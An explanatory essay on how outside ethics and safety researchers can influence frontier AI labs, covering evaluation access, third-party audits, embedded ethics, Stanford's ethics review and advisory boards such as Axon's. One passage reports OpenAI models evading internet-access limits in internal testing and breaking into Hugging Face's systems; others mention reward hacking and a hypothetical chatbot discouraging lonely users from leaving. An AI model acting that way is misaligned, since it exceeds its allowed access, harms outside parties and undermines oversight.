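# How outside ethics and safety researchers can influence frontier AI labs

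## Who the outside researchers are and what the labs control

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable in existence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Their decisions about a model affect its users, the workers who label its data and many people who never use it, but the companies hold almost all the evidence about those decisions. Outside researchers try to influence the labs in several ways. Some advise a lab or take a job there. Some test a model at the lab's invitation, or work temporarily in its offices as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Others study the public product without asking permission. A few governments have also begun to write outside review into law.

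In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that most of the American proposals they reviewed for licensed bodies to check AI systems center on catastrophic risk. They want such bodies to examine everyday harms as well. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have some stake in what these bodies do. Everyday harms are largely the subject of AI ethics, a research field with its own researchers and practices.

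### Ethics researchers and safety researchers

Ethics researchers study the moral and social consequences of AI, including whom a system treats worse, who did the work behind it and on what terms, how it affects people who rely on it every day, and whose values it expresses. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) sorts the measurable consequences into seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labor of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Many ethics researchers work in universities or in nonprofits such as the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both began in 2018.

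Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm through misuse, misaligned behavior (pursuing something their makers did not intend) or loss of human control. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines far more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its target without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise work they can no longer easily check. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

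*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the present form of both AI ethics and AI safety research from the mid-2010s, when companies began putting AI systems to practical use. Safety has never had its own peer-reviewed conference, and much of the work appears as preprints and blog posts. To compare safety papers with ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore had to gather part of their safety sample from 35 research labs and individual authors for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). Some of those labs build the models, so a safety researcher is more likely than an ethics researcher to have former colleagues inside a frontier lab, though nobody seems to have measured this.

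The separation between AI ethics and AI safety researchers is real, but probably milder than the headline figures from two studies suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model score 3,555 papers for how seriously each dealt with the other field, and put 95.4% of them in a category they call disengagement. But that category includes papers that cite the other field in passing, and a technical paper on the inner structure of a neural network may have no reason to discuss fairness. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. But in their data, 51% of authors with two or more papers fall into a mixed category because their papers match keywords from both fields. Researchers are also not always clearly outside the labs. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists posts at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

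A lab that invites only ethics researchers or only safety researchers does not get the other group's questions. For example, a specialist in loss of control will rarely ask how much the data workers were paid.

### Decisions in the making of a model

Labs build a model in stages that overlap and repeat. The outline here follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and includes one decision at each stage that an outsider might want to influence.

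A lab's employees and contractors start by collecting enormous amounts of text, images and audio, then remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. An ethics researcher might want a say in whether the lab uses writing or photographs without the owners' consent.

In the first round of training, called pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and software gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Along the way, the lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A safety researcher might want the lab to pause at a checkpoint and test the model for dangerous abilities before spending more on training.

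Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but no settled manner, and post-training shapes its behavior. In one common method, people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Somebody has to decide whose preferences count and whether to reward an agreeable answer as much as an accurate one. Ethics and safety research meet most directly here. Among the few papers that seriously try to join ethics and safety problems, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers.

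Developers usually alternate post-training with evaluation until they are satisfied with the results. At this stage, outside researchers can try to influence which harms developers test for and what result would count as a failure. These choices matter because a lab won't detect a harm such as emotional dependence if it never measures it.

Next, or often at the same time, the lab's own staff begin using the model, increasingly as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with software tools. Someone must decide what these agents can access and who monitors them. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the incident in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* to argue that testing a model shortly before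 release comes too late for some risks. Outsiders also know less about internal use than about any other stage.

Labs decide whether to release a model now, later or with tighter safeguards. They also keep updating it after release, so a test result from March may not describe the version people are using in June.

### What only the lab holds

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. The leading American labs mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private, along with much else.

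| What the lab holds | What it consists of | A question that outsiders struggle to answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Does the model's internal working match the reasons it gives? |
| Checkpoints | Saved versions from different points in training | Which round of training introduced a behavior? |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | Did it include private medical records? |
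| Logs | Records of what the model and its users did | How common is a harmful answer in ordinary use? |
| Staff knowledge | What employees remember about choices, warnings and failed tests | Did anyone object, and what happened next? |
| Power over the release date | The authority to hold a model back | Will a repair come before the public gets the model? |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds more items to this list, including records of computing use, board minutes and internal emails about approvals. Most outside evaluators see none of this. They have black-box access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs.

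Researchers with black-box access can test a chatbot for racial stereotypes, but they can't learn from its answers how much its content moderators were paid. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 sources that appeared afterward, most of them by outsiders. The outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously than the developers did. But only the developer can speak with authority about the origin of data, moderation labor, costs and infrastructure. In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule.

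Labs have reasons for secrecy besides avoiding embarrassment. Model weights are valuable enough to steal, and a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could help that person. But the company being evaluated decides how much secrecy these reasons justify. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. The labs' own safety policies allow them this discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, which provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which promises it "when available and feasible".

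### First-, second- and third-party evaluation

Writers on AI evaluation borrow three labels from older kinds of auditing. First-party evaluation is done by the lab itself, as when OpenAI's staff test a new model and publish the results in its system card, the document released with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. Second-party evaluation is work that the lab commissions from a contractor. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which set up an evaluation practice in 2026, as a case of a company commissioning and paying for evaluation. Third-party evaluation is done by an organization outside the lab that reaches its own conclusions, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

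*FLARE-AI* (2026) treats the three categories as points on a spectrum of independence, which fits the facts better than treating them as entirely separate. An outside body that funds itself may still need the lab's permission to begin and its consent to publish. The terms are also ambiguous. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), "third-party" covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include the lab's own employees on other teams. When a lab announces a third-party review, it is worth finding out who hired the reviewer and who can edit the result.

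*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) credits third-party evaluation with three strengths: the number of people willing to do it, their variety, and their freedom from commercial ties. The first two apply mainly to research on public products, which thousands of people can do, and they shrink when a lab picks one or two organizations for private access. Brundage and colleagues write that companies can see enough to judge the risk but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders, who may not have this conflict, often cannot see enough.

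### From access to a decision

Outside researchers can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no record of Kenya running the models itself. They hold that independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgment and report what they find without undue influence. Evaluators also need the means to run and repeat their tests and to sustain their work over time.

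Those conditions protect the evaluator's work but do not oblige a lab to act on it. Influence takes four steps. First, the researcher needs access to whatever the question requires. Second, she needs a finding backed by evidence good enough to survive the lab's objections. Third, the finding must be disclosed to people who can act on it or press the lab to act. Fourth, the lab must decide to change the training, a safeguard or the release date because of the finding. Outsiders often find it hard to establish that the finding caused the change, since the lab may have already planned it.

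A psychologist might suspect, for example, that a chatbot has begun to discourage lonely users from ending conversations, and that the latest round of training caused it. To check, she would need the model checkpoints from before and after that round. If the lab refused to share them, she could document the behavior in the public product but could not trace it to the training, and the lab could blame her prompts.

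Suppose the lab does hand over both checkpoints, but for only two days. She manages 40 conversations with each. The older version discourages the user from leaving in 6 of them and the newer version in 9. The gap is 7.5 percentage points, but its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance, is nearly 9 points, so she can't tell whether the versions really differ. With 2,000 conversations per version and the same rates, the standard error would drop to about 1.2 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

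Even if an outside researcher has enough time to get a result, the lab can suppress or ignore it. Her contract may let the lab remove non-public information from her report, including everything about the checkpoints, while the full report goes to a liaison officer who files it. Or the lab may let her publish, and its executives may read the whole report but still release the newer version of the model on schedule because users spend longer talking to it.

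## The case for involving ethics researchers, and the case against

The proposal to give ethics researchers a larger part in making frontier models has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a lab consults them. Suppose it plans to let a chatbot remember what users told it months ago. The lab sends a sociologist a description of the feature, gets back a memo about privacy and dependence, and decides for itself whether to act on it. In the strong form, the sociologist helps design the feature, choose the tests, and define what result would count as a failure. She also has some power over the release, such as a veto, a vote, or just a rule that executives must answer her objections in writing before launch.

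A lab gives up very little by consulting ethics researchers, so consultation needs little defense, but the strong form of involvement needs more because it takes authority away from people who now have it.

### Arguments for involvement

One argument for involving ethics researchers early is that by the time a model is nearly ready for release, the lab has chosen its data, decided which answers to reward and spent most of the money. In *Embedded ethics*, a proposal about medical AI, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) point out that ethics committees often first see a system when it reaches clinical trials, after much of the development is over. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, want academic researchers to think about social risks before they choose their data, models and evaluation methods.

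Some evidence suggests that late criticism achieves little. Reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared elsewhere. In 217 of them, the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, had new methods or procedures relevant to the concern. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

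That last detail suggests that timing is only part of the problem, because the reviewers had also lost their leverage. An early reviewer with no power over money or publication might do no better. The study also leaves out any authors who gave up a project because of a flag. And a lab can revise some choices long after release, such as how a chatbot answers a lonely user, but it can't easily remove someone's photograph from what a model has already learned.

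Another argument for involving ethics researchers is that engineers lack the relevant knowledge. McLennan and colleagues write that AI developers rarely have systematic training in ethics, yet must interpret general principles for themselves. They cite a review that found 84 documents setting out such principles. But *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* reports on focus groups in which developers were already deliberating about ethical problems in their work and wanted to know more. Some suggested adding bioethicists to their teams. People who build tools for hospitals may, however, be unusually alert to ethical questions.

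Bernstein and colleagues, who run an ethics review for research grants at Stanford University, describe more specifically what technical researchers miss. Several applicants wrote about risks to the volunteers in their experiments when the form had asked about risks to society. Others named a social risk and then argued that it was unlikely, without proposing to do anything about it. So outside help probably turns up problems that a technical team would overlook. But a gap in expertise only justifies consultation or training, not giving outside researchers a vote on the product.

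The argument from representation is that the people most exposed to harm from AI don't make the decisions about it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

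But an ethics researcher doesn't necessarily speak for the people AI affects. A professor who studies content moderators knows more about their work than most engineers, but the moderators didn't choose her to represent them. Stanford's review panel is made up of faculty, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation. The argument therefore supports involving affected people at least as much as it supports involving ethicists.

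It also matters which countries the outsiders come from and what they can do once invited. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In some, African researchers supplied data, language skills or limited design ideas while foreign institutions kept control. In others, they designed the evaluation themselves but depended on computing power or model access that others could withdraw. A few had more control over both but lacked the resources to expand or continue. Researchers who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. Twelve well-documented projects can't represent the whole continent, but the pattern also appeared in three international testing exercises, including the one Kenya joined, where the institutes that led the work also ran the models.

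These arguments don't quite show that ethics researchers need authority inside a lab. The better argument is that a lab may fully understand a harm and still have a reason not to address it.

### What developers report about social harms

The best evidence on this comes from Reuel and colleagues, who compared 186 launch reports with 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 come entirely from outsiders, 17 from developers, and 20 from developers who tested their own models alongside competitors'. They scored the detail of the reporting on seven kinds of social harm from 0 to 3: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

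| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | Data and moderation labor | Average over all seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

The table gives Reuel and colleagues' average scores for four large developers' own reports. Across all developers, only about 8% of launch reports included anything about the labor of preparing data and moderating content. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined over the years, but recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025.

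The gap between developers and outsiders is probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of these topics, while launch reports got a zero for every topic they left out. They also measured what companies published, and a company can test for bias without publishing the result.

Their ten interviews with developers give some of the reasons for the silence. One interviewee at a for-profit company said that bias gets reasonable consideration but that the company downplays it "given the current political climate." Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets more attention because, one interviewee explained, companies worry about their reputations.

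Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their accounts are consistent with the scores. Labs seem to give much more attention to social harms that could embarrass them than to those that are hard to measure or awkward to disclose, so it would be too strong to say that they neglect social harms in general. An ethicist who explained bias more clearly would not have changed the political climate, which is a reason to give someone outside the product team the power to insist on a test.

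### Everyday and catastrophic harms

Independent evaluators could in principle fill the gap, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that lawmakers and companies are designing independent evaluation mainly to prevent catastrophes. Their table of eight American laws and proposals partly supports this. Three focus on catastrophic risk, while the others let a state or an evaluator choose the risks, cover safety and risk more generally, or don't specify. But those three are the ones aimed directly at frontier developers or their models. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that helped employers reject qualified Black applicants would not meet that test, however many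 people it affected.

Their objection is partly about who uses the results. A hospital choosing software needs to know how a model performs with its own staff and patients. An evaluation of whether the model could help build a weapon doesn't measure that, even if the evaluator is completely independent.

The labs' own safety frameworks, which set out when a dangerous ability should trigger extra safeguards, have a similar focus. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) notes that most contain no trigger for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's is an exception, since it sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an independent ethics committee. Silva also used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics research. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with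 78% of the ethics papers.

That contrast is partly due to Silva's definitions, which classify research on harms to people and groups as ethics. The figures on race are more striking. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race in their titles or abstracts, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities there.

Safety researchers have serious reasons to prioritize existential risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that an existential catastrophe would leave humanity no chance to learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. People can discover and replace a biased hiring system, though too late for the applicants it rejected. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. With eight billion people alive, that works out to 240 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.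 The 3% is the weak point, because nobody can check such a forecast against past extinctions.

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) offers a different reply, drawing on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Besides the risk of a single decisive event, such as an AI takeover, there may be accumulative risks, in which smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer cope. For instance, job losses and unequal access to AI might feed polarization and instability. If so, some everyday harms deserve attention even from people who care only about catastrophes.

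The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues seem to take both kinds of danger seriously. They gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments carried on as before. Even with practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment as well as environmental harm. But "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A bad recession could pass the financial threshold without threatening extinction, so these estimates don't rebut the argument about irreversible mistakes.

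Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics of AI safety often say. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate social effects or about its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more anyway.

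This is good evidence about members of the public reading headlines, but much weaker evidence about a foundation dividing its grants or a lab assigning its engineers, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions some critics' claim that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry.

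Treating this as a choice between two separate subjects may also be a mistake. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms, and Roytburg and Miller propose shared research programs and venues. The irreversibility argument is a good reason to put more effort into preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't justify having no test for discrimination, since such a test would probably take a small part of a frontier lab's evaluation budget.

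### Embedded ethics

Research institutions have already tried some ways of involving ethicists early. "Embedded ethics" can refer to teaching ethics to engineers or to placing ethics experts in engineering teams. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* describes both and notes that big tech companies have also hired ethics experts. McLennan and colleagues use the term in the second sense. Ideally, an ethicist belongs to the team and works with the developers throughout planning, programming, testing and use. If a team can't afford that, an ethicist from elsewhere should join its meetings regularly. Calling one in only after the team notices a problem isn't enough, because the team may miss the problem.

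The ethicist's job is to identify moral questions, explain which ethical theory she relies on and why it suits the project, and work out options with the developers. The team should agree at the start on who makes the final decision and how to handle disputes. McLennan and colleagues allow the lead developer to make that decision, as a doctor does when consulting a hospital ethicist, but they also allow a more equal arrangement. Their example is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who has worked for years in a bioengineering institute at Harvard, where she attends lab meetings, helps draft research protocols and co-authors papers.

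This shows that such a role can last, but not how often it changes a design. McLennan and colleagues propose embedded ethics but report no measured results. They also say it should not try to govern development, because open conversation with developers depends on that restraint. The ethicist they describe would get the early access that the strong form requires, but not necessarily any power over release.

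### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review at Stanford has more definite leverage because it is tied to grant funding. American universities have institutional review boards to protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the research. In 2020, a group of Stanford scholars therefore set up a separate panel and persuaded a large AI funding program to withhold grants until applicants completed its review.

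Applicants submit a statement with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, set out principles for reducing those risks, and explain how their design follows them. The funder first selects proposals on merit. At least two panelists then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases, and either clears a proposal with comments or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. It can recommend against funding, but the funder makes the final decision.

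One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whose data the team would collect, whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those already likely to stay. In response, the team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and work with experts in educational equity.

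The review of a project on detecting stress at work ended less convincingly. In their statement, the researchers named surveillance by employers and repressive governments as a risk but offered no specific safeguards, so the panel asked which design features would address it. The researchers replied with plans for protecting data but did not say what should happen once someone commercialized the technology. The panel accepted their eventual promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in all their papers, although a company that adopted the technology could ignore those papers.

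In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further responses on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the smaller grants and received replies from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The 58% figure is imprecise because so few answered, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

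These results are encouraging for a new procedure, but they rest on researchers' own accounts. There was no comparison group, nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied partly because of the ethics review. The findings show that the process was tolerable and that many participants thought it had mattered, but not that the resulting technology did less harm.

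Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, reported that the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds. The panel or the researchers had raised concerns about bias in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Misuse is also a standard concern of safety researchers, so an ethics panel can consider more than everyday harms. In one case, a team building a tool to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realized that someone could use it to find poisons. The team asked for more guidance, which led the reviewers to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

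A frontier lab would need some equivalent of the grant money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a review before giving permission to hire interns or staff. Requiring one before granting access to computing power for a training run might work even better. But at Stanford someone else controls the money the researchers need, while a company that imposed this condition on itself could lift it as soon as the review became inconvenient.

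### Objections and replies

That possibility underlies the charge of ethics washing, which means using ethical language or the presence of ethicists to look responsible without changing what the company does. McLennan and colleagues report the suspicion that the tech industry favors voluntary ethics in order to avoid binding law, and the failure of some corporate ethics boards has added to that suspicion. They reply that embedded ethics may need backing from regulation or certification. They also want teams to report the issues raised, the reasoning behind decisions and any unresolved disagreements, as far as confidentiality allows. They seem right, but they concede a good deal to the critics. If a lab only consults an ethicist and publishes nothing about her advice, outsiders can't tell whether she made any difference.

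Capture can happen even when everyone is sincere. An ethicist who eats lunch with the developers every day may come to share their view of what is reasonable, and one who depends on the company for her salary or model access may avoid conclusions that put either at risk. McLennan and colleagues mention the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example of the unequal power involved. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing social ties and similar ideas about AI risk between evaluators and frontier company staff. They recommend barring evaluators from assessing companies in which they or their close relatives hold shares, and from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Such rules address financial conflicts much better than friendship or shared beliefs. An embedded ethicist's closeness to developers lets her influence early decisions but also makes her easier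 to capture, and no rule entirely removes that problem.

Critics can also object that nobody elected ethicists to make these decisions, and Silva cites work criticizing AI ethics for treating Western philosophy as if it applied to everyone. Nobody elected the lab's executives either, and somebody has to decide how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager. A lab therefore can't avoid imposing values by leaving ethicists out, but that doesn't mean ethicists should have the last word. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent checks, and would not let evaluators decide which risks deserve regulation. McLennan and colleagues want ethicists to offer several defensible options. On this view, an ethicist has a fairly good claim to demand a test or a written answer, but a weaker claim to decide alone whether a product should exist.

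Ethicists also disagree with each other. McLennan and colleagues acknowledge that AI ethics has no standard method. Stanford's panelists differed over how readily to recommend rejection and over when a badly designed study counts as an ethical problem. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. A lab could exploit this disagreement by choosing an ethicist likely to approve. Making ethicists state their assumptions helps, and so would letting someone other than the product team choose the ethicist. People who disagree about whether companion chatbots are a good idea may still agree that a lab should measure whether users become dependent on them.

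The worry about delay is reasonable too. Stanford HAI admits that ethics review takes extra time and expertise, and suggests adding one or two people to an existing review instead of creating a separate one. In the first year of Stanford's review, 25 of the 35 smaller proposals needed no further response. But delay matters more to a company that expects a competitor to release a model next week than to a professor waiting for a grant. The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues rated competition between AI developers and states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, at 3.49 out of 5 for both. If they are right, slowing down is partly a benefit, though a smaller one if only the more careful lab does it.

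Some critics think certain systems should not exist in any version. Bernstein and colleagues note that a perfectly unbiased face recognition system could still help an authoritarian state track down dissidents. An ethicist who made the system work equally well on all faces would make it fairer but also more useful to the police. McLennan and colleagues agree that ethicists should not assume technology is the answer to a social need. Still, both embedded ethics and the Stanford review mainly try to improve projects. The Stanford panel supported all 41 proposals in its first year, so there is little evidence that it would stop one.

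Stanford's reviewers can at least tell the funder when the risks outweigh the benefits, and a lab could give ethicists a similar right before a release. But helping to design a system makes little sense for someone who believes that no version of it is acceptable. Such a critic might do more good by campaigning against it from outside, though she would probably lose the chance to see the company's internal evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that open confrontation can sometimes be productive, for example by exposing whose evidence a field treats as authoritative.

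## Advisory councils, ethics boards and expert consultation

A researcher who advises a company can see some of its internal evidence without leaving her university post. She attends a few meetings a year and tells the company what she thinks of its plans. How much she achieves depends largely on terms the company sets before she joins: who chooses the advisers, what they get to see, when the company consults them, whether it has to respond, and whether they may speak publicly.

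### The terms of an adviser's appointment

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe the choices a company faces in setting up such a board. They consider the first members especially important, since a bad choice can cause the whole board to fail. The company's directors can appoint these members themselves or leave the task to a separate committee with the time and knowledge to vet candidates. If the board then picks its own new members, the company will find it harder to influence. Schuett and colleagues would also stop anyone from removing a member over the substance of a decision.

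Outside advisers depend on public information and what the company chooses to share. Managers can leave things out, send documents late or bury an important finding in a long report. Schuett and colleagues suggest that advisers get to know a few trusted employees and check one source against another. A board of employees learns more about the company, but senior managers can disband it, and its members may hesitate to oppose the people who control their careers.

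Some of the most important terms look like formalities, such as who can call a special meeting of the council. If only the company can, it could decide in April to release a model in May and leave the council to discuss it at its regular meeting in June.

Very few companies let a board overrule them. The only exception Schuett and colleagues found was Meta's Oversight Board, which can reverse the company's decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trustees run a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Such a contract can make a board's rulings legally binding, but a company that ignored one would only be liable for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expect many AI companies to refuse even this limited commitment. A frontier lab would also give up more than Meta does, because holding back a model could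 lose the lab its lead over competitors, while restoring a deleted post has little effect on Meta.

A board without binding power can still publish its advice, unless its members have promised to keep it confidential. The board may also do some harm, because other teams might assess risks less carefully if they assume it will catch whatever they miss.

The table compares three bodies on these terms. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is not a frontier lab, but its board left a much fuller record than most.

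| | Google's external advisory council, 2019 | Axon's AI ethics board, until 2022 | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the advisers | Google | Axon chose the first members | OpenAI |
| What they saw | Probably very little, since it closed after a week | Products in development, including some that Axon had not announced | Work on well-being, parental controls and a planned adult mode |
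| When the company asked them | Google planned four meetings a year | Two formal meetings a year, with other contact in between | Regular check-ins and recurring meetings |
| Whether it had to answer | It had no binding power | Axon had promised to consult the board but could reject its advice | OpenAI keeps the final decision |
| Whether they could speak publicly | Google planned a public report of the discussions | The board published reports | OpenAI's announcement sets out no rule |

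### Google's council and Axon's board

Two of the eight appointments to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council were controversial. Employees petitioned Google to remove the two members, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how the company had set up the council. Google closed it a week after announcing it. The council hardly had time to advise on anything, so its failure is mainly evidence about appointments. Consulting staff beforehand might have revealed the problem.

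Axon's board had years to work, and the nine members who eventually resigned believed they had made a difference. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they credit the board with keeping face recognition out of Axon's products, getting the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and leading it to support laws controlling license plate readers. This is their own account, but The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) also traces the decision on face recognition to the board's work. Unusually, the board had the help of the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, which did research for it and drafted its reports, so the members, who received modest fees, didn't have to rely on Axon's staff to write up their conclusions.

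In 2021, Axon told its ethics board that it wanted to put Tasers on drones. After more than a year of discussion, the members voted 8–4 in May 2022 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need, and they had started writing a public report.

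On June 2, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would station Taser drones in schools and other public places and use AI surveillance to activate them. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which its operating principles required. Nine of the roughly twelve members resigned on June 6.

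Axon's board did well on most of the five terms. It saw products early, published its views and had a promise of consultation, but it could not enforce that promise when Smith was in a hurry.

### Resigning in protest

Axon paused the drone project, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Accounts differ on whether the resignations came first. The Markup reports that Axon halted the project after them, while Noor Al-Sibai writes in Futurism that Axon was already pulling the school plan when the members left. The online magazine Input reported that unnamed sources had hinted to NBC News the previous Friday that a mass resignation was possible. If so, the threat may have influenced Axon before anyone resigned, although the company was also facing plenty of criticism from others.

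Axon's other critics also used the departures. A foundation that held Axon shares put forward a proposal to end the drone project, complaining that the company had not sought meaningful input from its ethics board. In January 2023, the Policing Project (2023) and the nine former members released the report on the drone. They recommended, among other things, that any use require approval from local lawmakers and that a human always make the decision to fire.

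But in April 2023, Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots carrying "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon had not shipped any Taser drones by then. The Markup found that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. An Axon executive leads the council that replaced the board, and The Markup could find no public reports from the council.

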